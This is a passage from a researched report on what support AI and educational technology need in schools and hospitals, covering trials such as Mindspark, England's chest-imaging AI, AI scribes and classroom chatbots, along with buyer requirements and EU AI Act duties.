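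Mindspark produced no gain on the schools' own examinations, so an official who judged the rollout by those results would have called it a failure. The examinations tested eighth-grade work, but the average eighth grader in these schools did mathematics at a fourth-grade level, and more than 97% of the mathematics questions that Mindspark gave eighth graders were below their grade. Teachers seem to have understood this, since nearly all told interviewers that Mindspark was useful, but mainly for understanding and not for examinations.

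In the third year, the programme saved money by sharing each lab assistant among three or four schools. Use fell by about half. The company saw this in its data and worked with the schools to fix it. Use recovered within a few months but was still about 15% lower over the year. The estimated annual gain fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi. Both falls could be due to chance, and no schools kept a full-time assistant for comparison. But pupils learned about as much per hour on the software as before, which suggests that the assistants had helped mainly by keeping pupils at the computers.

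Educational Initiatives had also planned a version in which schoolteachers would run the labs, with one coordinator for several schools. The *EI Investment Assessment Executive Summary* from the Global Innovation Fund, a funder of the project, says this version was dropped because a similar rollout was expected in more than 2,600 schools in the state of Andhra Pradesh, but that rollout never happened. By 2024–25, Mindspark was in 2,217 government schools with more than 266,000 pupils. Recent versions have had the equivalent of one assistant for every eight schools, less support than the Rajasthan trial ever tested.

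Andhra Pradesh adopted a different adaptive program, made by ConveGenius. EducationWorld reports that a randomised trial there, with 14,000 pupils in 120 schools between 2023 and 2025, found learning gains about 2.3 times as large with the program as without it. Adaptive programs' success in government schools is therefore probably not limited to Mindspark or to one state.

### The 5 percent problem

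American schools usually buy mathematics software without reserving six periods a week for it. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) examined four studies of such software that seemed to show good results. Khan Academy's researchers had reported a gain of 0.26 standard deviations (SD), and studies of i-Ready, DreamBox and IXL had reported gains of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.14 SD. All four figures were for pupils who used the software as recommended. For Khan Academy that meant at least 30 minutes a week, which 4.7% of pupils in the study did.

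If the other 95% gained nothing, the average gain across all pupils would be about 0.012 SD, too small for any school to notice. The pupils who used it enough may also have been those who would have done well with any kind of practice. A study of another program, Zearn, in Washington, DC, found that the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to come from richer areas, though the Khan Academy study found no such pattern.

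The 5% figure has become more general in retelling. Horn (2024), in *The solution for the ‘other 95 percent’ to learn math*, wrote that roughly 5% of pupils reached the minimum in each of the four studies, but Holt gives an exact figure only for Khan Academy and describes the others as "similarly low".

Providers answer that pupils who use their software more get better results. Holt objects that this is only a correlation, and a teacher he quotes points out that motivated pupils are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy. The objection is fair, but research on Mindspark gives the providers some support. In Delhi, comparing heavier and lighter users gave about the same estimated gain per hour as the random offer of a place did. So for at least one product, motivation alone did not explain the link between use and learning. The providers' headline figures still don't show what a school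 gets for its money, because it pays for all of its pupils and most of them hardly use the software.

Holt does not think providers are clearly to blame, but some of the reasons for low use are product flaws that a better tool would fix. A seventh grader using one program had to "isolate the variable" but had no way to look up what "isolate" meant. Another program took points away from pupils who watched a video explaining their mistakes, so few watched.

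Other reasons lie in the schools. The DreamBox study found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on what pupils liked. Korbey (2025) reports that teachers have little time for practice of any kind because they have to cover more than two dozen topics a year. A well-designed program would face the same shortage of time. Rajasthan's schools solved this by timetabling three mathematics periods of 35 to 40 minutes a week on Mindspark for each class, at least three times the time Khan Academy recommends.

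### What the software did and what people still had to do

In Rajasthan, software taught eighth graders whose mathematics ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level. Their teachers got an introduction to the program but no coaching in how to teach, and pupils still learned more. This counts against the claim that a tool helps only if staff learn to work differently. Tablets in Pakistan also bypassed teachers, and they did harm, but unlike the Rajasthan software they did not adapt to the pupil.

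A tool seems to need less support when it does a whole job. Mindspark chose the lesson, taught it and marked the answers. After a sepsis alert, someone still has to examine the patient and start treatment. Penda's clinicians could ignore good advice because their tool also relied on them to act on it. More accurate alerts would waste less staff time, but hospitals would still need someone to respond to them.

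Kaiser and Rajasthan both invested in more than the tool, mostly in things other than training. Kaiser paid for nurses with no patients of their own, and Rajasthan's schools gave up part of their timetable. Individual teachers and nurses cannot make changes like these, however well they understand the software, because managers control the rosters and timetables.

Spending on staff cannot make up for a tool that finds too few of the right patients. Before spending that money, a hospital can check the tool by running it silently and counting the flagged patients whom doctors were treating late. This is not hard to do, since all four health systems in the 2026 study ran Epic's old model silently alongside the new one. If the count is five in 1,000, as it was at Michigan, the hospital needs a better model before hiring more nurses.

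## Does today's AI need less support than earlier technology?

Today's AI might need less support than laptops or electronic records did, if support mainly makes up for a tool's weaknesses. Chatbots improve every few months, and a school or hospital that uses one may get a better model without buying anything new. By comparison, hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model waited four years for the second.

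Getting people to use AI also takes less effort. *Artificial intelligence in K–12 schools* reports that in a 2025 RAND survey, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school, and 53% of English, mathematics and science teachers said they used it for teaching tasks. A chatbot accepts ordinary sentences, so nobody has to learn menus or codes first.

The same features may also create a need for more support. A chatbot that accepts any question will also do a pupil's homework. Its answers tend to read well whether or not they are right, so someone with the relevant knowledge has to spend time checking them. And when a provider changes its product every few months, what staff learned in training may no longer apply.

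On the evidence so far, people need less support to start using AI than they did with earlier technology, but it is much less clear that AI needs less support to improve learning or health.

### England's chest-imaging programme

In 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) in England launched a £21 million programme to put AI into chest imaging at 66 of its 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run its general hospitals. The trusts bought the software through 12 regional networks. Depending on the product, it looked for signs of lung cancer and other conditions on X-rays or CT scans, or moved urgent images to the front of the queue, but a person still made every decision.

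Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks. The NHS had expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools with patients in December. The three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, and no site went live before May 2024. The tools were running in 24 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

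Most of the delay came before radiologists had software to learn. Sixteen suppliers bid in the ten networks and only two won contracts. Some of the losers accused the networks of bias or brought legal challenges. Some members of the selection panels were not confident they could tell the bids apart. Trusts used different imaging systems, so engineers often had to connect the software separately in each one. Each trust also wanted safety and privacy paperwork on its own forms, and some of the committees that approved it rarely met. Trusts with a dedicated project manager got through this work more easily. In other trusts, health staff did it on top of their normal jobs.

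Eight networks trained "super users", clinicians who learned from the supplier and then taught their colleagues. The training covered what the software displayed and the rule that staff should read an image themselves before looking at the AI's reading. It did not address senior clinicians' worries about who would be accountable if the AI missed a disease. One site could not limit the tool to trained staff because its imaging system did not control access for each person. It decided to keep a training log, but staff recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where the system has more users and they change more often.

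Ramsay and colleagues conclude that these obstacles mirror those researchers have found with other health care innovations. AI also brought new ones, because few people in the NHS had bought it before and there was little guidance. Nothing in the programme therefore suggests that AI is easier to introduce than earlier hospital software. However, more training for radiologists would have done little to solve the problems with contracts, computer systems and committees.

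The final evaluation came out in March 2026, and three of the researchers summarised it in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Where the researchers could measure it, the software had prioritised about 90% of the images highly suspicious for cancer. After the launch, some trusts followed up more patients and others fewer, and the researchers could not establish why. The analysis found lower overall costs than before the launch, but this is somewhat uncertain because the trusts had recorded their costs incompletely. The health gains were negligible.

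These results are before-and-after comparisons, and they may reflect only a few places. In *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) published a plan to collect detailed local data from three of the 66 trusts.

The researchers were surprised by how many trusts could not monitor the AI's effect on their services. The programme had required data from before the launch as a condition for releasing money, but it apparently did not consider the ability to monitor results when choosing sites. Some trusts had moved IT staff or clinicians into project management, and the new managers' inexperience sometimes delayed the launch. At one site the supplier went bankrupt and the trust had to stop using the tool, much as Los Angeles had to switch off Ed.

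Use has kept growing. *Healing 'pilotitis'*, an article by the consultancy KPMG published in Civil Service World in July 2026, reported that AI was in everyday use across 64 trusts and supported one in three chest X-rays in England. Neither figure measures whether patients are better off.

### Faster X-ray reports but no faster diagnosis

The Nuffield Trust's researchers found better results in trusts without a serious shortage of CT scanning. A randomised trial by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, helps to explain why CT capacity might matter. The analysis covered 93,326 chest X-rays from five English trusts, all requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. The same software read every X-ray, and on randomly chosen days it also alerted radiology staff to the images that looked abnormal so that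 they could report those first.

| Median time from X-ray to | Days without alerts | Days with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The typical wait for a CT scan was longer than the wait for a diagnosis because many of the scans were unrelated to the X-ray. Among scans done within two weeks of the X-ray, the median wait was eight days in both groups.

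Everyone who reported X-rays had training on the software, so a lack of training cannot easily explain the result. The alerts saved about 13 hours, while the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days. In an earlier, smaller trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

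Changing practice without AI therefore seems to have achieved something that adding AI to existing routines did not. This casts doubt on the hope that better software will spare hospitals the reorganisation, and on the assumption that the reorganisation needs the software. However, the earlier trial included only 49 cancers, and neither trial tested the two changes together. Woznitza and colleagues did not require trusts to change their routines because they wanted to measure the effect of the alerts alone. They advise hospitals not to use AI to reorder the queue in this setting, but suggest that an alert might help if it led to an immediate human review and then further tests.

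The trial does not show whether AI helps staff to spot cancer, because staff could see its readings throughout. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI marked as abnormal and a person reported as normal. Half of these 53 waited more than 106 days for a diagnosis. But acting on every AI finding would have created a lot of unnecessary work. The AI and the staff disagreed about 30% of the X-rays, and experts who reviewed 26,505 of these found nothing that needed action in 81%.

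### AI scribes

If any AI tool can do without much support, it should be the AI scribe, because the doctor only has to talk to the patient as usual and correct the draft note.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, describes a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Physicians with either scribe found their work significantly less demanding and less exhausting. The wider evidence is less certain. The review's pooled estimate of the time saved on notes is 0.24 standard deviations (SD), but the likely range runs from a saving of 1.10 SD to a loss of 0.61 SD. Scribes reduced burnout on average, but another hospital that introduces one might see no effect.

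*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* summarises three randomised trials. In one, AI scribes cut the time physicians spent on notes by about 9.5%. A doctor who spends two hours a day on notes would save about 11 minutes. The scribes in that trial also made clinically significant errors, which the physicians had to correct.

Less careful studies report larger benefits. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among clinicians at six American health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. It compared clinicians with themselves a month earlier, so the fall could partly reflect enthusiasm for something new. In the simulated consultations in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, scribes cut the time spent on notes by 69% but did not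 significantly shorten the consultations.

Doctors who use scribes for most of their notes, usually defined as 60% to 70%, report the largest benefits, according to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. Other doctors might gain less even if coaching led them to use scribes as often, because doctors probably use a scribe more when it already suits their patients and their way of talking. The trial of 238 physicians compared scribes with usual practice, not with scribes plus coaching, so it can't show whether coaching would help.

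Teaching doctors to check the drafts more carefully might reduce the time saved. A hospital that judged its AI scribes only by minutes saved would conclude that the training had failed, even though it might have made patients safer.

### Chatbots in schools

Doctors want the clinical note and it matters little who typed it, but pupils are supposed to learn from doing the work, so a tool that does it for them can keep them from learning.

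There is still little good evidence on this. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review of 818 papers, found 20 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested AI with students in American schools. An update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues in November 2026 brought the total to 52, and five of the new studies did.

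The reviewers found that students often do better work while using AI, but the gain may not last when they work alone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found in 2026 that such gains often disappear and sometimes reverse, according to *AI is in nearly every classroom*.

The best-known example is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others practised without AI. A third group used a version of the chatbot with guardrails, which gave hints based on teachers' guidance instead of simply giving the answer. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower than the group without AI on an exam they took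 unaided. The guardrails reduced the harm, but as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, this does not mean that students learned more with guardrails than without AI.

Later trials only partly support the common conclusion that students need a chatbot with guardrails, or at least some advice on using an ordinary one. The table shows four of these trials alongside the Turkish one. The details come from Walker and colleagues, except for the Nottingham trial, which *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes.

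| Students | AI | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in Turkish high schools | GPT-4 | Plain chatbot or one with guardrails | Plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 17%; guardrails reduced the harm |
| 572 at the University of Nottingham | ChatGPT | Free use or free use with brief written advice | Neither group differed from students without AI |
| 241 in German schools, grades 7 to 9 | GPT-4o | Standard chatbot or one with added prompts about study strategies or the value of the subject | No significant difference in knowledge |
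| 199 at American colleges | GPT-5 | Answer and explanation at once, or hints first | Higher scores with the immediate answer |
| 770 in Taiwanese high schools | GPT-4o | Practice problems in a fixed order, or in an order adapted to each student | Adapted order raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.15 SD |

Written advice, the cheapest kind of support, had no effect in an experiment in Nottingham, but that experiment lasted less than an hour and taught students some Esperanto. A term of lessons on using AI well might have more effect. There is some evidence that skill matters. In a trial with 179 American undergraduates, those who were better at prompting the chatbot and checking its answers learned more from it.

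Withholding answers is not always best. Walker and colleagues suggest that the guardrails in Türkiye may have worked because teachers supplied the content, while the hints that did worse in the American trial came from the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a semester-long trial with 329 students, in which those who got direct feedback had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect on it. Beginners often did not know what to do with the prompts.

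AI could need less support from schools if good design can replace some of the training they have to give new teachers every year. A provider has to build guardrails only once, but the trials have not yet shown which designs work reliably.

### AI for teachers and tutors

Two trials of AI for teaching staff had opposite results. Tutor CoPilot gave online mathematics tutors suggestions for what to say to pupils during lessons. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils, it raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by 4 to 14 percentage points. The pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most, so the software seems to have given those tutors part of what training would.

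Sungu and colleagues gave a random subset of 193 teachers in Türkiye a GPT-4o chatbot for a semester to help with planning, marking, feedback and administration. Test scores did not change on average, but they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Pupils also became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce teaching materials and made few changes to them.

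The trials did not isolate the reason for the difference, but the design of the tools may explain it. Tutor CoPilot gave tutors expert suggestions when they had to respond, much as the clinical systems advised doctors as they made decisions. The Turkish teachers used a general chatbot and had to work out for themselves what to ask and whether the results were any good. Weaker teachers may be least able to do that. If so, people need more support with a general chatbot than with a specialised one, even though the general one is easier to start using.

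Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) tested a much more demanding approach in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. University teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, with technical help from the researchers. Most built something other than a general assistant, such as a tutor that asked questions before giving answers, or simulated customers or managers for students to interview. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would start a term later.

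In exams without AI, students in classes that started immediately did 0.32 SD better (likely range 0.06 to 0.59), or 0.26 SD better when every class counted equally. That is a large gain for a technology that had done harm in Türkiye. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the Turkish trial of guardrails, so the different results are unlikely to come from one team being optimistic and the other sceptical.

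Li and colleagues credit the teachers' control over the tools. Their trial cannot confirm this, because no class got a ready-made chatbot and no teacher got help redesigning a course without AI. Spending weeks thinking about where students get stuck may improve a course by itself. University teachers also usually set their own exams and would have known whether they were using AI, although Li and colleagues left out classes whose exams had changed meaningfully. The work continued after launch. Of the 25 teachers who used AI, 36% described technical trouble and continued adjustments, and one rewrote the instructions several times because the chatbot kept giving away answers.

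In a trial in Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. They set the goals, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results. The trial included 1,423 pupils in grades seven and eight, and those who had these lessons scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than those who had ordinary ones. Google helped to run the study. The gain came from the AI and the new lesson format together.

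Only one of these school trials comes close to the four-group design that could separate the effect of a tool from the effect of a change in routine. Oreopoulos and colleagues gave a random share of 6,997 American middle school students an AI tutor inside their mathematics software. Separately, they randomly chose which students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The AI tutor slowed students down and did not improve what they remembered later. Combined with the three-in-a-row rule, it helped on one question they had practised, but not on the wider test.

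That result is weak evidence that the AI tutor and the rule were complements. The rule was also a software feature, not support for teachers. A district that bought the AI tutor after reading that AI works when schools change their routines would have gained very little from this change.

### Would a stronger model change the results?

Newer models have replaced most of those in the trials. A reading comprehension study published in 2026 tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The Turkish trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also out of date. The third column of the table is a judgement based on what seems to have limited each tool.

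| Result | AI tested | Would a stronger model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot lowered exam scores in Türkiye | GPT-4 | Probably not, if students can still ask it for answers |
| Teachers' chatbot lowered pupils' motivation | GPT-4o | Perhaps, if its materials needed less adapting |
| Penda's clinicians left much good advice unused | GPT-4o | Only a little, since most of the advice was already sound |
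| AI scribes saved a modest amount of time | DAX Copilot, Nabla and others | Probably, because doctors would have fewer errors to correct |
| X-ray alerts did not speed up diagnosis | qXR, version 4.0 | Not while patients wait as long for a CT scan |

Woznitza and colleagues also doubt that modest differences in accuracy would change their result. A model accurate enough to order a CT scan by itself might change it, but the hospital would then have changed who makes the decision, and would still need an available scanner.

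A stronger model could reduce what students learn from homework. Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics program. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, their odds of answering the text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The graphs gave some protection because students found them hard to enter, but chatbots that can read a photograph of the screen remove that obstacle.

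The best evidence that newer models need less support comes from tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. Each AI tutor had only two sets of instructions, one for planning lessons and one for teaching. If a model can teach well with so little preparation, schools may not need to design elaborate guardrails. But people studying for the GRE have a strong reason to learn and gain little from having a chatbot do the practice questions, so the result may not apply to a 13-year-old who wants to finish homework due tomorrow.

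Companies have more experience than schools of using AI while the models change. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. Developers could use AI tools without limit. Some had started before the announcement, but it set off a much larger wave of adoption, so even software engineers did not all take up AI without a push from their employer.

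The announcement itself barely changed output. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and grew to about 1.5 times its earlier level as they used it more. The company came close to doubling its output only in the tenth month. He and colleagues found no clearly larger gain after any of the three much-praised models released during the study.

This suggests that practice mattered more than the latest model. The developers also kept improving even though the company replaced its main AI coding tool during the study. The evidence is not conclusive, because developers chose how much to use AI, the records do not show which model they used, and the last release came only two months before the study ended. The developers use computers all day and had unlimited access to AI, which few nurses or teachers have.

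The extra output doubled the number of code changes per reviewer. People increasingly approved changes without comment, while automated checks took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat, so quality may not have suffered. In a hospital, the same pattern would mean doctors signing more AI-written notes and reading fewer of them closely, and mistakes there can be harder to notice and undo.

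Because products change so often, some researchers are running shorter trials. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes one in which teaching practitioners randomly offered some English pupils an AI tutor called Medly for science revision, while others revised as usual. The trial was designed for technology that keeps changing during the evaluation. A school could repeat such a trial after a major update, with and without training for its teachers, to check whether the earlier result still holds.

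## What buyers should have in place before they deploy

A school that wants to repeat its tests after each update needs staff with time to run them. Technology budgets often leave that time out, largely because of how schools and hospitals pay for technology.

### Why support gets cut

Money for technology often comes as a one-off grant or loan, such as the bonds that paid for the Los Angeles iPads, and it may cover equipment but not salaries. But support costs money every year, because staff leave and products change.

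Devices are easier to count and to show to voters than coaching visits. Peru's laptops, for example, came with little help for teachers.

Buyers can easily compare licences priced per pupil or per doctor, but they may mistake the licence fee for the whole cost because the invoice doesn't show how many hours staff will need. Support is also easy to cut later to save money. When Rajasthan's Mindspark programme shared each lab assistant among several schools, it saved money immediately, but the fall in use appeared only in the company's data.

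Budgets leave out much of the staff time that a rollout takes. In England's chest-imaging programme, each regional network received between four and nine bids, and Ramsay and colleagues report that some panel members struggled with the amount of technical documentation. Clinicians were therefore spending time on the software before anyone had bought it. The longer visits at Penda's clinics were a similar hidden demand on staff time.

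These cases do not show how often buyers cut support by accident and how often they doubted that it would help.

Rules can protect funding for training. From 2002, a US federal grant programme for school technology required districts to spend at least a quarter of their grant on professional development. Such a rule ensures that districts spend money on training, but not that the training is good.

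### Do readiness scores predict success?

Before spending anything, a buyer can ask whether its staff are ready. Bryan Weiner, an American health services researcher who published the best-known theory of readiness in 2009, defined it as staff's shared commitment to a particular change and shared confidence that together they can carry it out. Their commitment depends on how much they value the change. Their confidence depends on whether they understand what it demands, have the people, money and time for it, and think the moment is right. According to the theory, staff who are ready try harder, persist when things go wrong and cooperate more, so the rollout goes better.

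Readiness in this sense applies to one change at a time. A hospital can be ready for AI scribes and unready for sepsis alerts.

In 2014, Christopher Shea, Weiner and colleagues turned the theory into a questionnaire called Organizational Readiness for Implementing Change (ORIC). Staff rate about a dozen statements about commitment and confidence from 1 to 5, and researchers average the answers. The average can hide disagreement between groups. If ten doctors on a ward answer 5 and ten nurses answer 2, the ward scores 3.5, which looks fairly good, but the rollout is in trouble if the nurses have to answer the alerts.

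There is little evidence that high scores predict successful rollouts. In 2008 Weiner and two colleagues examined 43 readiness questionnaires and found limited evidence that most of them were reliable or valid. The 2014 tests of ORIC mainly showed that it measures commitment and confidence consistently, not that high scorers do better. A proper test would survey staff at many hospitals before a launch, let hospitals with low scores go ahead too, and compare patient outcomes between high and low scorers.

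The scores may also predict poorly. Staff who have never used a tool are guessing, and clinicians at Johns Hopkins came to trust their sepsis alerts partly by seeing that they were right. If funding depended on the score, managers would have a reason to make sure it was high.

The Council of the Great City Schools, which represents large American districts, and CoSN published a readiness checklist for generative AI in 2023. It covers leadership, operations, data, technology, security and legal risk. It can help a district notice that it has no privacy agreement with its provider, but completing it does not show that pupils will learn more.

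In *Assessing organisational and technological readiness for artificial intelligence implementation*, Dzramado, Lasim and Owusu-Aboagye (2026) plan to review the evidence on Ghana's public health service. There is little research on AI there, so they intend to infer readiness for AI from studies of electronic records. That is reasonable for internet connections and data quality, which both technologies need, but less convincing for staff skills, since entering data correctly is different from judging whether a chatbot's advice is sound.

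A survey is still a cheap way to find problems. If nurses score low on confidence, the hospital can ask why before it buys an AI tool. But a good score doesn't justify skipping the steps that follow.

### Seven requirements

Seven requirements have some support from past rollouts. The prices given for them are for a hypothetical English hospital that wants AI scribes for 200 outpatient doctors, each of whom sees 1,500 patients a year. All the prices are invented, including the £70 for an hour of a doctor's time.

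The hospital should start by writing down which practice will change. For the scribes, it might be that doctors correct and sign each draft note before calling the next patient. The X-ray alerts in England did not shorten the wait for a CT scan. Writing down the whole route to diagnosis there would have led planners to consider scans. Ramsay and colleagues describe how one of the chest-imaging networks did plan that step, using a code that required a CT scan within 72 hours when an X-ray strongly suggested cancer.

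Writing a statement of which routines the hospital expects to change takes a few meetings. The best objection is that nobody can foresee how people will use a general tool such as a chatbot, and a plan written too early may rule out the best uses, but the hospital can revise the statement after three months. If it cannot name one routine it expects to change, it should at least know that it is paying for an experiment.

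The rollout also needs a named person in charge. In the chest-imaging programme, trusts with a dedicated project manager prepared more easily. In one trust, the clinical safety officer joined a longer project meeting to go through the safety documents, which sped up approval. This evidence comes from interviews, and trusts that can spare a project manager may be better run anyway. A half-time project lead would cost the invented hospital £35,000.

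A project lead can do little without authority over rosters and timetables, which Kaiser and schools in Rajasthan had to change. A senior manager should therefore own the rollout, with the project lead doing the daily work.

Paid staff time is the most expensive requirement. Four hours of training for each doctor would cost £56,000, and an hour each with a coach would cost £28,000, because it takes up the coach's time too. Doctors will have this time only if the hospital cancels clinics or pays for cover. Otherwise they will train in the evenings or not at all.

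The evidence for paying for coaching is mixed, since neither the trials of teacher coaching nor Penda's first study can show how much coaching adds to a tool. AI scribes have saved time in trials that did not test extra coaching, so the hospital could reasonably object that it may not need £84,000 of coaching. It could test this by coaching a randomly chosen half of its doctors and checking whether they do better than the rest.

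Buyers can also use the time that a tool saves to train staff. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* cites City Health Care Partnership, which turned time gained from AI scribes into protected time for wider education. But staff need their first training before launch, when the tool has not yet saved any time.

The fourth requirement is a local test in which staff don't see the tool's output. For the scribes, the software would draft notes for 500 consultations while doctors wrote their own, and reviewers would then count the errors in both sets. At 12 minutes per consultation, the review would take 100 hours and cost £7,000. The hospital would also have to tell patients about the recording.

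The evidence for such tests is strong. Epic's first sepsis model did much better at some hospitals than at others, and Michigan's figures showed that few patients stood to benefit from the alerts. Ramsay and colleagues found that some trusts tested the chest software on old images, then ran it in "shadow mode" before clinicians could use it.

A hidden test, in which staff never see the tool's advice, can show whether the tool is accurate but not how staff will respond to it. A school cannot test a pupils' chatbot this way, because the chatbot does nothing until a pupil types. The school would have to run a small trial instead, with an exam that pupils take without the chatbot.

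After the launch, the hospital should measure whether staff act on the advice. Penda did this and discovered that its clinicians were not following good advice. Most tools already record whether staff act on advice, so measuring it costs little. For the scribes, the hospital could track the share of consultations in which doctors use one and how much they correct the drafts.

Staff may start to treat the measure as the goal. A doctor under pressure to respond to alerts can click through them without reading, and a doctor who never corrects a draft may have stopped checking. Ignoring bad advice is also good practice. A panel of doctors, like the one in Penda's larger trial, can judge when clinicians were right to ignore the AI's advice, but that takes more time than counting clicks.

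Of the seven, only a comparison group can show whether the tool caused an improvement. The hospital could randomly choose half of its doctors to start three months before the others. An analyst for one day a week would cost £12,000, and the doctors who waited would lose three months of any benefit.

The evaluation of the NHS AI Lab, a £143.5 million programme, shows why buyers need a fair comparison. Hajar Mozaffar, who worked on the evaluation, writes that hospitals using an AI tool for strokes removed clots mechanically in 5.7% of cases, compared with 3.6% nationally. The tool may well have helped, but if the hospitals that adopted it already had better stroke services, they would have been ahead without it.

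Mozaffar objects that traditional evaluation is too rigid and slow for digital change, and recommends continuous evaluation that helps managers adjust as they go. A staggered start is compatible with that and delays half the doctors by only three months. A better objection is that one hospital has too few doctors. With 100 in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a time saving of about 0.40 SD. The average saving across studies of AI scribes is 0.24 SD, and detecting that as reliably would take about 270 doctors in each group, so several hospitals would have to pool their results.

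Finally, the hospital should set a date and a threshold for stopping. Without them, the AI provider can always blame a poor result on the J-curve. Dayton's schools, for example, renewed their AI contract without any concrete measure of its results. The hospital can base the threshold on its own budget. For the budget worked out below, the threshold would be a saving of about 1.3 minutes per consultation.

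A fixed date could also end a rollout that would have succeeded. A buyer that judged Cognitive Tutor or Peru's internet connections after one year might have given up on them. The hospital can reduce this risk by setting early thresholds for use and later ones for outcomes. If fewer than half of the doctors are using the scribe after three months, the hospital should find out why. It should wait a year before judging the time saved. The board should approve the thresholds before the launch, because managers who championed a purchase will be tempted to lower them.

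### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law. It calls the buyer a "deployer" and places the heaviest duties on those using "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes these duties:

- Deployers must assign oversight of the system to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".
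- They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.
- They must stop using it, and tell the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Employers must tell workers before using it in the workplace.
- Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

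The duty to provide "necessary support" is the closest the Act comes to requiring complementary investment. That duty covers only the people who oversee the system, and deployers remain free to organise their own resources.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses, which include software that decides school admissions or evaluates pupils' learning. The date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late, and only one standard was ready by October 2026. A homework chatbot or a scribe that only writes notes would probably not count as high-risk even after the duties take effect.

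Schools and hospitals are already barred from using AI to infer the emotions of pupils or staff, except for medical or safety reasons. Those that deploy AI must also take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way.

Deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they only have to support the development of that literacy and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the European Commission wanted to drop the duty on deployers altogether, and that the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form.

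The European Union's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains the change by saying that strict duties did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The old rule might not have achieved much either, judging by the trials of short written advice and one-off courses. But a buyer can now comply with a modest course, whether or not staff learn anything from it.

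In the United States, the best-known standard for hospitals is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, wrote it with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends that hospitals:

- designate someone with technical expertise to lead the use of AI
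- check tools on local data and keep monitoring them
- train staff for their particular roles
- report safety problems confidentially to an independent body
- keep the hospital's board informed of how AI is performing.

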